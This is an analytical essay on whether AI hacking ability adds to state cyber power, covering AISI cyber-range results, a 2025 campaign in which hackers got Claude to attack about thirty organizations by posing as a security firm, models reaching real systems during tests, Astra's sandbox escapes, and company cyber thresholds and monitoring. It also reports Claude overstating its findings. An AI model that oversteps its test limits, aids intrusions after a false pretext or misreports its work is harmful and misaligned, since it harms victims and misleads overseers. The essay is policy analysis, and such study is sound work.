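The models began with no login details and a single goal, to get control of the research department's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest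 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models skip the initial break-in and reach internal systems directly.

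Some of these shortcuts would matter less to a state than to a criminal. An agency might get a model without safeguards from its developer, and it has other ways to get a foothold, such as the email attachment Sandworm used to get into the Ukrainian power companies. The absence of defenders matters more, because a state operation has usually failed if someone notices it on the first day.

The range was also small and had no real users or cloud services, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version will test outside attackers separately from those who already have a foothold.

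Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model could take over a hardened network. Both findings can be true because a network contains many machines, accounts and settings, and an attacker may be able to combine small weaknesses in several of them. Irregular often tested the model against a single product, which offers fewer such combinations. States want access to both networks and individual products, but breaking into the most closely guarded phones and other devices probably still requires human experts.

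### Staying hidden

The evidence that AI can do a state's hacking work is weakest for stealth. Irregular's evasion score rose only from 51 to 52 percent, despite a large general improvement in hacking skill. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Since it averaged 100 percent in the other two groups, the two it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. The sample is small, though, and a few very hard tasks could hold the average down.

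AISI's ranges don't show whether a competent security team would have caught the models. The Last Ones didn't penalize models for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to alarms. The models did get past Zero Energy's automated protection, so they can handle some defensive software.

Sulmeyer argued on ChinaTalk that AI may help more with persistence than with any other stage of an operation. To stay in a system, an intruder has to look like a normal part of it and adapt as it changes, which is hard for a person to do remotely. A model that could read the system's records all day might do it better. The argument is reasonable, but the test results don't yet support it, because a typical Zero Energy run lasted less than two days, while Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years.

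### Choosing targets

In all of these tests, people gave the model its target. A state has to decide which of thousands of companies and ministries are worth the risk, and that depends on what its leaders want to know. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

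Models could still help hackers map possible targets, identify the poorly protected ones, and read what they steal. Bulk theft of the kind Chinese hackers practice would be more useful if a model could quickly sort the stolen documents. An agency's analysts would still have to work out which secrets matter to their government, although the model might help.

### Infrastructure

Hacking requires servers and accounts that victims can't easily trace, even when a model does it. Models can do some of the routine work of setting these up, and in the Zero Energy runs they made their own tools. But an attacker who uses AI also needs reliable access to a good model, which was not on Smeets's 2022 list of requirements.

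If the attacker rents the model from its developer, the company can monitor the attacker's requests, close the account, and train the model to refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although about one request in twelve still got through, an attacker whose operation needs hundreds of forbidden steps would run into many refusals, and each one gives the company another chance to notice the operation.

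An agency can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would be less capable. It could also reach an agreement with a developer or steal a model. A government's relations with AI companies can therefore affect what its hackers can do.

### Producing an effect

Zero Energy ended when the model recovered an administrator's password data, so the model did not have to copy out any secrets or damage anything. Cooling Tower comes closer to sabotage because it includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version's three successes show that a model can complete such an attack when nobody is defending.

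Real sabotage has required detailed knowledge of the target site, which Sandworm and the makers of Stuxnet took a long time to acquire. A model can read manuals far faster than a person, and might have caught the address error in Sandworm's second attack. It cannot deduce how the equipment in a particular plant is wired, but it could help steal the drawings that show it.

Sulmeyer thinks the final stage may gain least from AI, but he was thinking mainly of theft, where hackers might extract more data in less time but would still be extracting data. Buchanan raised the possibility that a model like Mythos could be used to sabotage critical infrastructure. The British NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on such infrastructure within two years. The agency is also urging organizations to invest in security, and no AI-run attack of this kind is publicly known to have caused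 serious physical damage.

### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. They persuaded Claude to help partly by telling it that it was working for a security company on legitimate tests.

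Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. People still made the most important choices, including picking the targets and approving the move from probing a network to attacking it. Claude also made mistakes that could have ruined an operation. It sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

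This case suggests that tests of models working alone are a poor guide to what states can do with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out the same month Anthropic detected the campaign, and AISI found it reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An organized group could still get a lot of work from a model of that generation by splitting the job into pieces and checking the results.

Reports of a campaign against Asian government bodies followed in August 2026. By the autumn, hackers of many kinds were using ready-made programs that let a model run attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the rise the NCSC had seen since September. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

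The NCSC found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI used tools a typical attacker could already get. The AI still helped because it worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little. But it was noisy, which made it easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be quieter.

The rise in attacks took some time to appear. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that even in early November, officials had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found. Attackers had found enough use for AI in exploiting old weaknesses.

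This evidence reveals little about the most capable agencies. Officials mostly see attacks that victims notice, and a careful agency would avoid a public tool that is easy to detect. It might already be using a much better model in ways nobody has discovered.

### What would 1,000 networks cost?

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, or roughly $11 an hour for a model that can break into a well-built network. At that price, attacking 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000 in model use. The runs would take about 15,400 hours one after another, but an attacker with enough computing power could do them all at once.

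This sum leaves out a lot:

- The median is the cost of a typical run. The total depends on the average, which could be considerably higher if a few networks took very long.
- The 12 successful runs were all on the same network. They show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy, and give much weaker evidence about 1,000 different networks.
- The attacker needs a model without safeguards, which OpenAI does not sell to just anyone.
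- Someone has to get the initial foothold that the router error provided.
- Security teams would catch some of the attempts. If one victim works out how the model got in and tells others, the same method may stop working elsewhere.
- The attacker needs untraceable servers, staff to supervise the runs and analysts to make sense of what comes back.
- If the victims find out who did it, the attacking state may face sanctions or retaliation.

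Other omissions make the sum too high. Many real networks are much easier to break into than Zero Energy, and an exploit that works on one may work on hundreds of others without another 15 hours of research. Prices are also falling. The same job cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be $16.8 million, which many governments could afford. The model's price is therefore unlikely to limit a state. Access to an unrestricted model, the risk of discovery and the supply of people who can use the results are likely to matter more.

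### Does AI loosen the trilemma?

Maschmeyer argued that hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. AI seems to help most with speed. A model can take over an office network in less than a day, a job that would take a human team weeks. If preparation takes less time, defenders have less time to discover it.

AI could also make it easier for a state to do heavy damage while keeping control of the attack. The state could assign a separate AI agent to each target instead of releasing software that spreads by itself, like NotPetya. Each agent could check whose computer it was on before doing any damage, and stop if the computer was in the wrong country. No public case shows a state doing this successfully, but it would remove one of the main reasons large attacks get out of control.

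The attacker would then have to control the agents. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. If leading AI companies can't always confine a model to a test, a spy agency may struggle to keep a thousand agents to their assigned targets. It could have people approve each important step, as the hackers did in 2025, but the operation would lose some of its speed.

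Buchanan is optimistic about what automation can do for attackers. On ChinaTalk, he pointed out that Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya all had automated parts, which let them reach a scale that manual work could not. In 2020 he and his colleagues concluded that AI could in theory help at every step of an operation, and he said Mythos made that conclusion "far more robust". But his examples also support Maschmeyer's argument, since NotPetya got out of control and Buchanan said it was unclear whether North Korea had meant WannaCry to be an attack.

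He still thinks hacking is better for shaping than for signaling, even with AI. Brandishing a model like Mythos might bring a state some prestige or deterrence, but it would also prompt rivals to look for the flaws.

Sulmeyer described hacking as a race between attackers who know about a flaw and defenders who have to find it, fix it and distribute the fix. AI can speed up both sides. He thought Mythos could give Ukraine the advantage if Russia had nothing like it, which suggests the gap between rivals matters more than their absolute level of skill. Buchanan questioned whether governments could adapt to the technology at all.

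AI weakens the older skeptical arguments less than the test scores might suggest. Gartzke's argument that victims gain nothing by giving in after an attack does not depend on hacking being slow or expensive. Cheaper attacks may still give the victim a reason to negotiate if the attacker can strike again after every recovery. But the attacker would need new ways in each time, and the defenders would be looking for them.

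Maschmeyer's argument also still holds in part, because AI has clearly helped hackers learn a system but has not yet clearly helped them stay hidden in it. According to Martin, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, saw the danger in old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find on an enormous scale, and said that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us".

Scale alone could make a state more powerful through espionage. A spy agency that can enter ten times as many networks and read what it finds there will learn more, even if defenders catch some of the intrusions. Scale helps less with pre-positioning unless the intruders can also stay hidden, because access that the victim discovers before a war is of little use once the war begins.

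## Which cyber capabilities do AI safety frameworks treat as dangerous?

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When these companies set thresholds for hacking, they mostly focus on two abilities: helping people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison by an industry group that includes the largest developers, treats these two as an emerging consensus. The companies seldom have states' expert hackers in mind when they set these thresholds.

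### Comparing the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one, called cyber uplift level 1. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* bases its threshold on how much a model helps a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Microsoft has four levels, and the table shows the top two.

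Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier version in April 2026, according to the company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The abilities in Meta's row come from the earlier version, and the row's other columns follow the new framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold.

| Threshold and ability named | Attacker assumed | Harm counted | What crossing the line requires |
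|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | A malicious user of any skill, or the model acting on its own | A much larger volume of existing kinds of attack | Strong security for the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use |
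| OpenAI, Critical: develops working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal | "Unilateral actors" of any kind, or the model acting on its own | Catastrophe from the hacking of military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
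| Google, cyber uplift level 1: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to raise the expected harm | Any "threat actor" | Additional harm "at severe scale", with no figure | Security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, and a documented argument before release that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Amazon: gives material help in discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person | Significant harm to the public | Additional safeguards or a pause in deployment |
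| Meta: takes over a well-protected corporate network automatically, finds and exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, or enables fraud on a very large scale | States and others, with high or low skill | Catastrophic outcomes | Safeguards that Meta has defined, put in place and validated |
| Microsoft, High: gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for instance by discovering zero-days or developing complex malware | Someone with low to medium skill | Disruption or destruction, including of critical infrastructure | Additional safeguards |
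| Microsoft, Critical: helps a beginner exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables experts to attack hardened targets in new and effective ways | A beginner, or a "well-resourced and expert actor" | No separate definition | Additional safeguards |
| Anthropic: no cyber threshold | None | None | Nothing specific to hacking |

OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya, which caused somewhat more than $10 billion in damage, would fall short by roughly a factor of ten. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to prevent afterward. Salt Typhoon's theft of phone records doesn't fit this criterion well, since any harm from it would probably come slowly and be hard to trace.

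The definition of High has also varied a little. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes it as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is a lower bar than automating them. The framework itself mentions zero-day exploits only under Critical, although the flaws it counts under High could include zero-days.

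The meaning of "hardened" is similarly unclear. AISI called Zero Energy hardened although it lacked the latest patches, while Meta's earlier framework gave "fully patched" as an example of good protection. The same test result could therefore put a model over one company's threshold but not another's. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as good security, or on how much help is "significant".

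Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability, even though its safety policy has no cyber threshold. Two of the policy's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage their users, and one covers automated research. An earlier version described a dangerous level of "Cyber Operations", which included discovering chains of zero-day exploits. The current policy's changelog suggests that Anthropic dropped this description in a rewrite in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview.

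Anthropic does cover hacking in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with California law. The framework sorts models into tiers by their capabilities, including cyber offense. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for laws requiring the largest developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks, including cyber, and submit them to independent evaluation.

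### From threshold to decision

A company usually starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with its AI and how. This account specifies an attacker, a target, a technique and the likely damage, often drawing on real cases such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya. The company then looks for the steps where attackers usually get stuck, because an AI model that helps only with the easy steps won't add much danger. For an attack on a power grid, for example, the company might ask whether AI could shorten the fourteen months that Sandworm spent learning to use the control systems.

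The company then tests whether its AI can get past those obstacles. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to use it.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several other kinds of test, including cyber ranges and capture-the-flag exercises, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. Companies may also ask experts to probe the model by hand. Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have the model with similar people who use a search engine or other tools. A company that relies on testing models alone, without human users, has to infer how much they would help a beginner.

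Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment, because no single score is enough. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. Outsiders may contribute tests or opinions, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board.

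A developer can also make this judgment before the evidence is complete. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened security and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. GPT-6 Astra later became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

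Once a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, the company has to choose safeguards and show that they work. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, and protect the weights from theft. OpenAI also lists "trust-based access" as a safeguard, which means giving a capability only to users it has vetted. These safeguards limit who can use the model or what they can do with it, but they don't remove the capability.

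### With and without the model

Developers usually look at uplift, a comparison with what the attacker could do anyway. If a beginner could get the same help from a textbook, refusing to give it would inconvenience honest users and prevent very little harm. A rough way to write the comparison is:

extra harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose that 10,000 beginners try to attack companies each year, and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. Their successful attacks rise from 10 to 100. A professional team that attempts 50 attacks and already succeeds in 40 of them can gain at most 10 more successes. These invented numbers show why a developer might worry more about beginners. But the professionals might be the greater concern if each of their attacks does a hundred times as much damage, or if the model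 lets them attempt far more than 50.

The result also depends on the baseline. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI asks whether an attacker could achieve the same outcome with existing tools, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Fixed baselines like these capture the total improvement across successive models. If a company compared each model only with the one before, small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any single release crossing the threshold.

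Amazon instead counts only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research or tools, so its baseline rises as those improve. If another company releases a capable open-weight model, Amazon's own model may no longer add much.

OpenAI and Google consider competitors later, when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google may likewise consider whether a rival's model already gives attackers the same help.

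### The legal definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they face fines if they break their commitments.

The act covers the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. But the act covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people approved the most important steps. An attack organized that way might not be covered, however much damage it did.

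SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If the NSA lawfully used a model to break into foreign networks, any resulting damage would fall outside the definition. The exemption would not cover the same attack by a foreign intelligence service.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of attacks. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists cyber offense among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess, and focuses on large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can add to this risk by making such attacks easier for malicious newcomers, or by increasing the impact of offensive operations in general, which could include helping experts.

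The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by government agencies or private contractors. A developer that sells a model to the public still has to follow the act's rules for general-purpose models, but a system built only for an intelligence service would fall outside the act. In both California and Europe, a government can therefore use AI for hacking in ways that the rules on AI risk don't cover, although other laws may still apply.

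According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, AI companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The similarity between the laws and the frameworks is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers independently reached the same view of the danger.

### Where states appear

Meta is the most explicit about states as attackers. It considers state and non-state actors and distinguishes between people with high and low skill. Microsoft's Critical threshold includes a well-resourced expert, which could easily describe an intelligence agency. OpenAI's thresholds don't mention states as attackers, but they would cover a state that attacked with OpenAI's model. The description of its Critical threshold mentions military systems as possible targets.

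The Frontier Model Forum found that frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It suggested that such attackers might get less immediate value from AI and be "more attentive to international norms and values", but acknowledged that they could also do great harm. The argument that they get less value is weaker for a model that finds new flaws than for one that mainly explains things experts already know. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US and UK governments attributed to the Russian military, also shows that state hackers don't always follow international norms.

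States appear more clearly as possible thieves of AI models. Google writes that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but the security it recommends at this threshold is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google reasons that stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation, because automated defenses and other adaptations could limit the damage if someone stole the model. It recommends stronger security for models that can automate AI research.

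Anthropic also reserves its most demanding security for dangers other than hacking. It recommends that developers protect models that can automate research even against users and thieves backed by top-tier states. The companies have therefore considered state attackers, but have mostly judged that hacking ability alone does not justify the security needed to keep them out.

The frameworks hardly mention governments as customers for hacking tools. OpenAI makes trust-based access conditional on users not creating a risk of severe harm under its threat model. A hospital's security team could plausibly meet that condition, and so could an intelligence agency that wanted to collect secrets quietly. Anthropic's policy mentions AI systems that governments may use, but the risk it addresses there is that the AI might sabotage its users. Governments otherwise appear mainly as partners who help with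 testing or receive warnings.

### Why developers focus on misuse

AI safety frameworks focus on misuse partly because a company can specify the harm and test for it. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and the company can measure whether models are getting closer to causing it. A company can design an experiment to test whether a model could help a beginner break into a hospital's network, although this is difficult. It would be much harder to test whether a model would change the balance of power between the United States and China, because that also depends on what capabilities each government already has and how it responds.

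Secrecy makes this worse, because to measure how much a model helps the NSA, a company would have to know what the agency can do without it. OpenAI moved nuclear risks to a less formal research category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It didn't apply this argument to state hacking, but the same difficulty exists there. A government could arrange classified tests, though the public would probably not see the results.

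A company can also act against misuse by refusing a request, closing an account or delaying a release, but it can't stop a rival government from building its own model. Developers have another reason to concentrate on harmful use. If they treated every model that is good at hacking as dangerous in anyone's hands, they would have to deny those models to people who fix security flaws in software.

These are good reasons to begin with misuse, but a framework can go further, as Anthropic has twice done. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So a threshold can treat a government's gain in capability as dangerous, at least when the government is trying to build weapons of mass destruction.

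The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's current policy covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The policy lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but not hacking. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess. The main test is whether AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. Anthropic revised the test in April 2026 and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

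## Do those thresholds also track state power?

Partly. Developers' highest cyber thresholds name abilities that intelligence agencies have spent decades and a great deal of money acquiring. But developers wrote them to prevent sudden, large-scale harm, while much of what states want from hacking is quiet and slow. Four tests help to find where thresholds and power part ways:

- Content: does the threshold name abilities that states pay for?
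- Actor: does a gain for an intelligence agency count, or only a gain for a novice?
- Harm: would quiet espionage or pre-positioning register at all?
- Consequence: does crossing the line restrain whoever holds the model, or only outsiders?

GPT-6 Astra is the best model to test these on because OpenAI rated it Critical, the top level in its framework, and published a long account of its reasons.

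### A ladder of attackers

The actor test needs a scale that runs from hobbyists to the best spy agencies. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing 32 experts, six of them government security specialists. The scale has five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions and extends the work from models' weights to the methods for building models.

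| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with varied expertise and state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
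| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND made the tiers to help AI companies decide how well to guard their model weights, so each tier describes an attacker trying to steal them. The tiers fit less well when the attacker is using the model to hack someone else. They also classify operations, so one agency can appear in several tiers. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on its whole hacking program, which is less than the budget of the largest OC5 operation.

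Amazon's moderately skilled attacker belongs at OC1 or OC2. Microsoft's High threshold starts at about the same level, and its Critical threshold covers both a beginner at OC1 and a well-resourced expert at OC4 or OC5. Meta explicitly includes states, so it covers every level. OpenAI and Google don't tie their thresholds to a level, although the security Google recommends against thieves protects only up to roughly OC3. Anthropic has no cyber threshold and therefore no assumed attacker.

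*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the policy of Magic, a startup that builds AI for programmers. One attacker in the policy is a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. This attacker doesn't fit any single level of RAND's scale, having the skill of OC1 or OC2 but the time and money of OC3. RAND could treat skill and money as rising together because attackers had to hire their experts, but an attacker with a good model can buy some of that expertise as computing time.

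### How OpenAI rated and released GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among them, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved security. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's internal controls. OpenAI isolated the computers on which models run code and cut the riskier ones off from the internet. Detectors monitor Astra's internal activity whenever it uses tools and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.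 This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical, but the halt was only partial. OpenAI held back its largest training run until August 28 and continued other work on Astra under the new rules. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical and that the new rules were the safeguards. But in its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still only planning the update.

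OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. The strongest evidence came from a test in which its own security experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents, and the experts could supervise it but not give it ideas. After 29 hours it had escaped the browser's sandbox, though on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to escape the sandbox in the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

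These results are more impressive than Irregular's browser case, and they seem to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra could not beat fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or its test conditions more restrictive. Its tests had no public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model access to the web.

A model can qualify as Critical by developing zero-day exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but two systems are hardly "many". OpenAI also considered other results, including a test in which Astra broke into 10 of 22 software components similar to those that help contain OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into one. The Critical rating seems reasonable on this evidence, but a company more reluctant to assign it could have argued that Astra fell just short.

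On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and software developers access within days. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added several systems that can stop an answer partway through. One monitors the model's internal activity and can pause the text while another checks whether it is harmful. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version, and OpenAI can ban them. A separate monitor checks whether the model is exceeding its user's instructions.

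Before the release, OpenAI spent about 200,000 chip-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

The public version completed 2.4 percent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, code that proves a flaw is real by using it. Daybreak Blue, a less restricted version for vetted defenders, completed 92 percent. It also completed 76.9 percent of tasks that simulate an attack on a client's network, compared with 7.4 percent for the public version. But it fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced hacking requests, so it still has substantial restrictions. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and said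 it would limit access by high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

### Astra and the four tests

The capability described in the Critical threshold is a good marker of state power, since any serious intelligence agency would want a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a current browser. Astra can also work out what a program does without its source code, which attackers often lack when the target is a foreign phone or an industrial controller. It solved 99.2 percent of the problems in SRE-Bench, a test of this skill, within four attempts.

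OpenAI doesn't name some other abilities an agency would want, such as choosing targets and interpreting stolen documents. Magic's threshold comes closer to describing an agency's job because it includes access to a major government's classified information that was previously out of reach.

OpenAI's wording meets the actor test better than its measurements do. OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and its framework tracks outcomes that couldn't be achieved with existing tools at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost. An agency that can already break into phones would therefore count if a model let it break into far more of them. An OC4 budget of $10 million would pay for about 23,000 runs at $429 each, the cost of GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy. OpenAI's published results show what Astra can do, but it is hard to infer from them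 how much an agency would gain.

Developers have good reason to worry about novices too. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, with ransom demands as high as $500,000. This person probably could not have carried out those intrusions without AI, though an OC5 agency could have.

The thresholds mostly do not count quiet espionage as harm. OpenAI examined three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. A copy of Salt Typhoon's campaign would not fit any of them. Pre-positioning is covered somewhat better, because OpenAI asks whether the model makes it easier to "sustain an intrusion" on the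 way to one of these disasters. Meta's earlier framework went further by including the comprehensive theft of a company's most important intellectual property.

The consequence test gives a mixed result. Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to delay Astra, pay for a lot of monitoring and hold back training. These restraints governed how the company built and secured the model. Once OpenAI had complied with them, it could keep using the model, while the public got a version that refuses most offensive work.

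OpenAI's safeguards also depend on permission. Its list of harmful actions that Astra might take on its own includes attacks on live outside targets "without explicit trusted-user authorization". The exception for authorized attacks is presumably meant for security firms that test their clients' networks. Still, as with EternalBlue, the same attack can be acceptable or harmful depending on who approved it.

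### The case that thresholds track power

Finding zero-days in well-protected systems and turning them into reliable exploits was long the work of leading agencies and the few companies that supplied them. OpenAI wrote that operations using zero-days are among the most serious threats because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Agencies value zero-days for the same reason. OpenAI was thinking about catastrophe when it set its highest threshold, but a spy agency might have set one close to the same place.

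The lower threshold, High, may track state power as well. In RAND's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason hacking has not had broad strategic effects, and he expects AI agents to relieve that shortage. If he is right, High, which is defined as removing the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, measures almost exactly what has held states back. But he also mentions other obstacles, including the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects, and a model that is good at writing exploits may not help much with those.

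Security against theft strengthens the argument. A rival state that stole Astra's weights could remove the refusals and run the model on its own computers. By guarding the weights, OpenAI keeps a scarce capability from that rival, whether or not it sees itself as serving American power. The threshold would then track state power through its effects as well as through the capabilities it describes.

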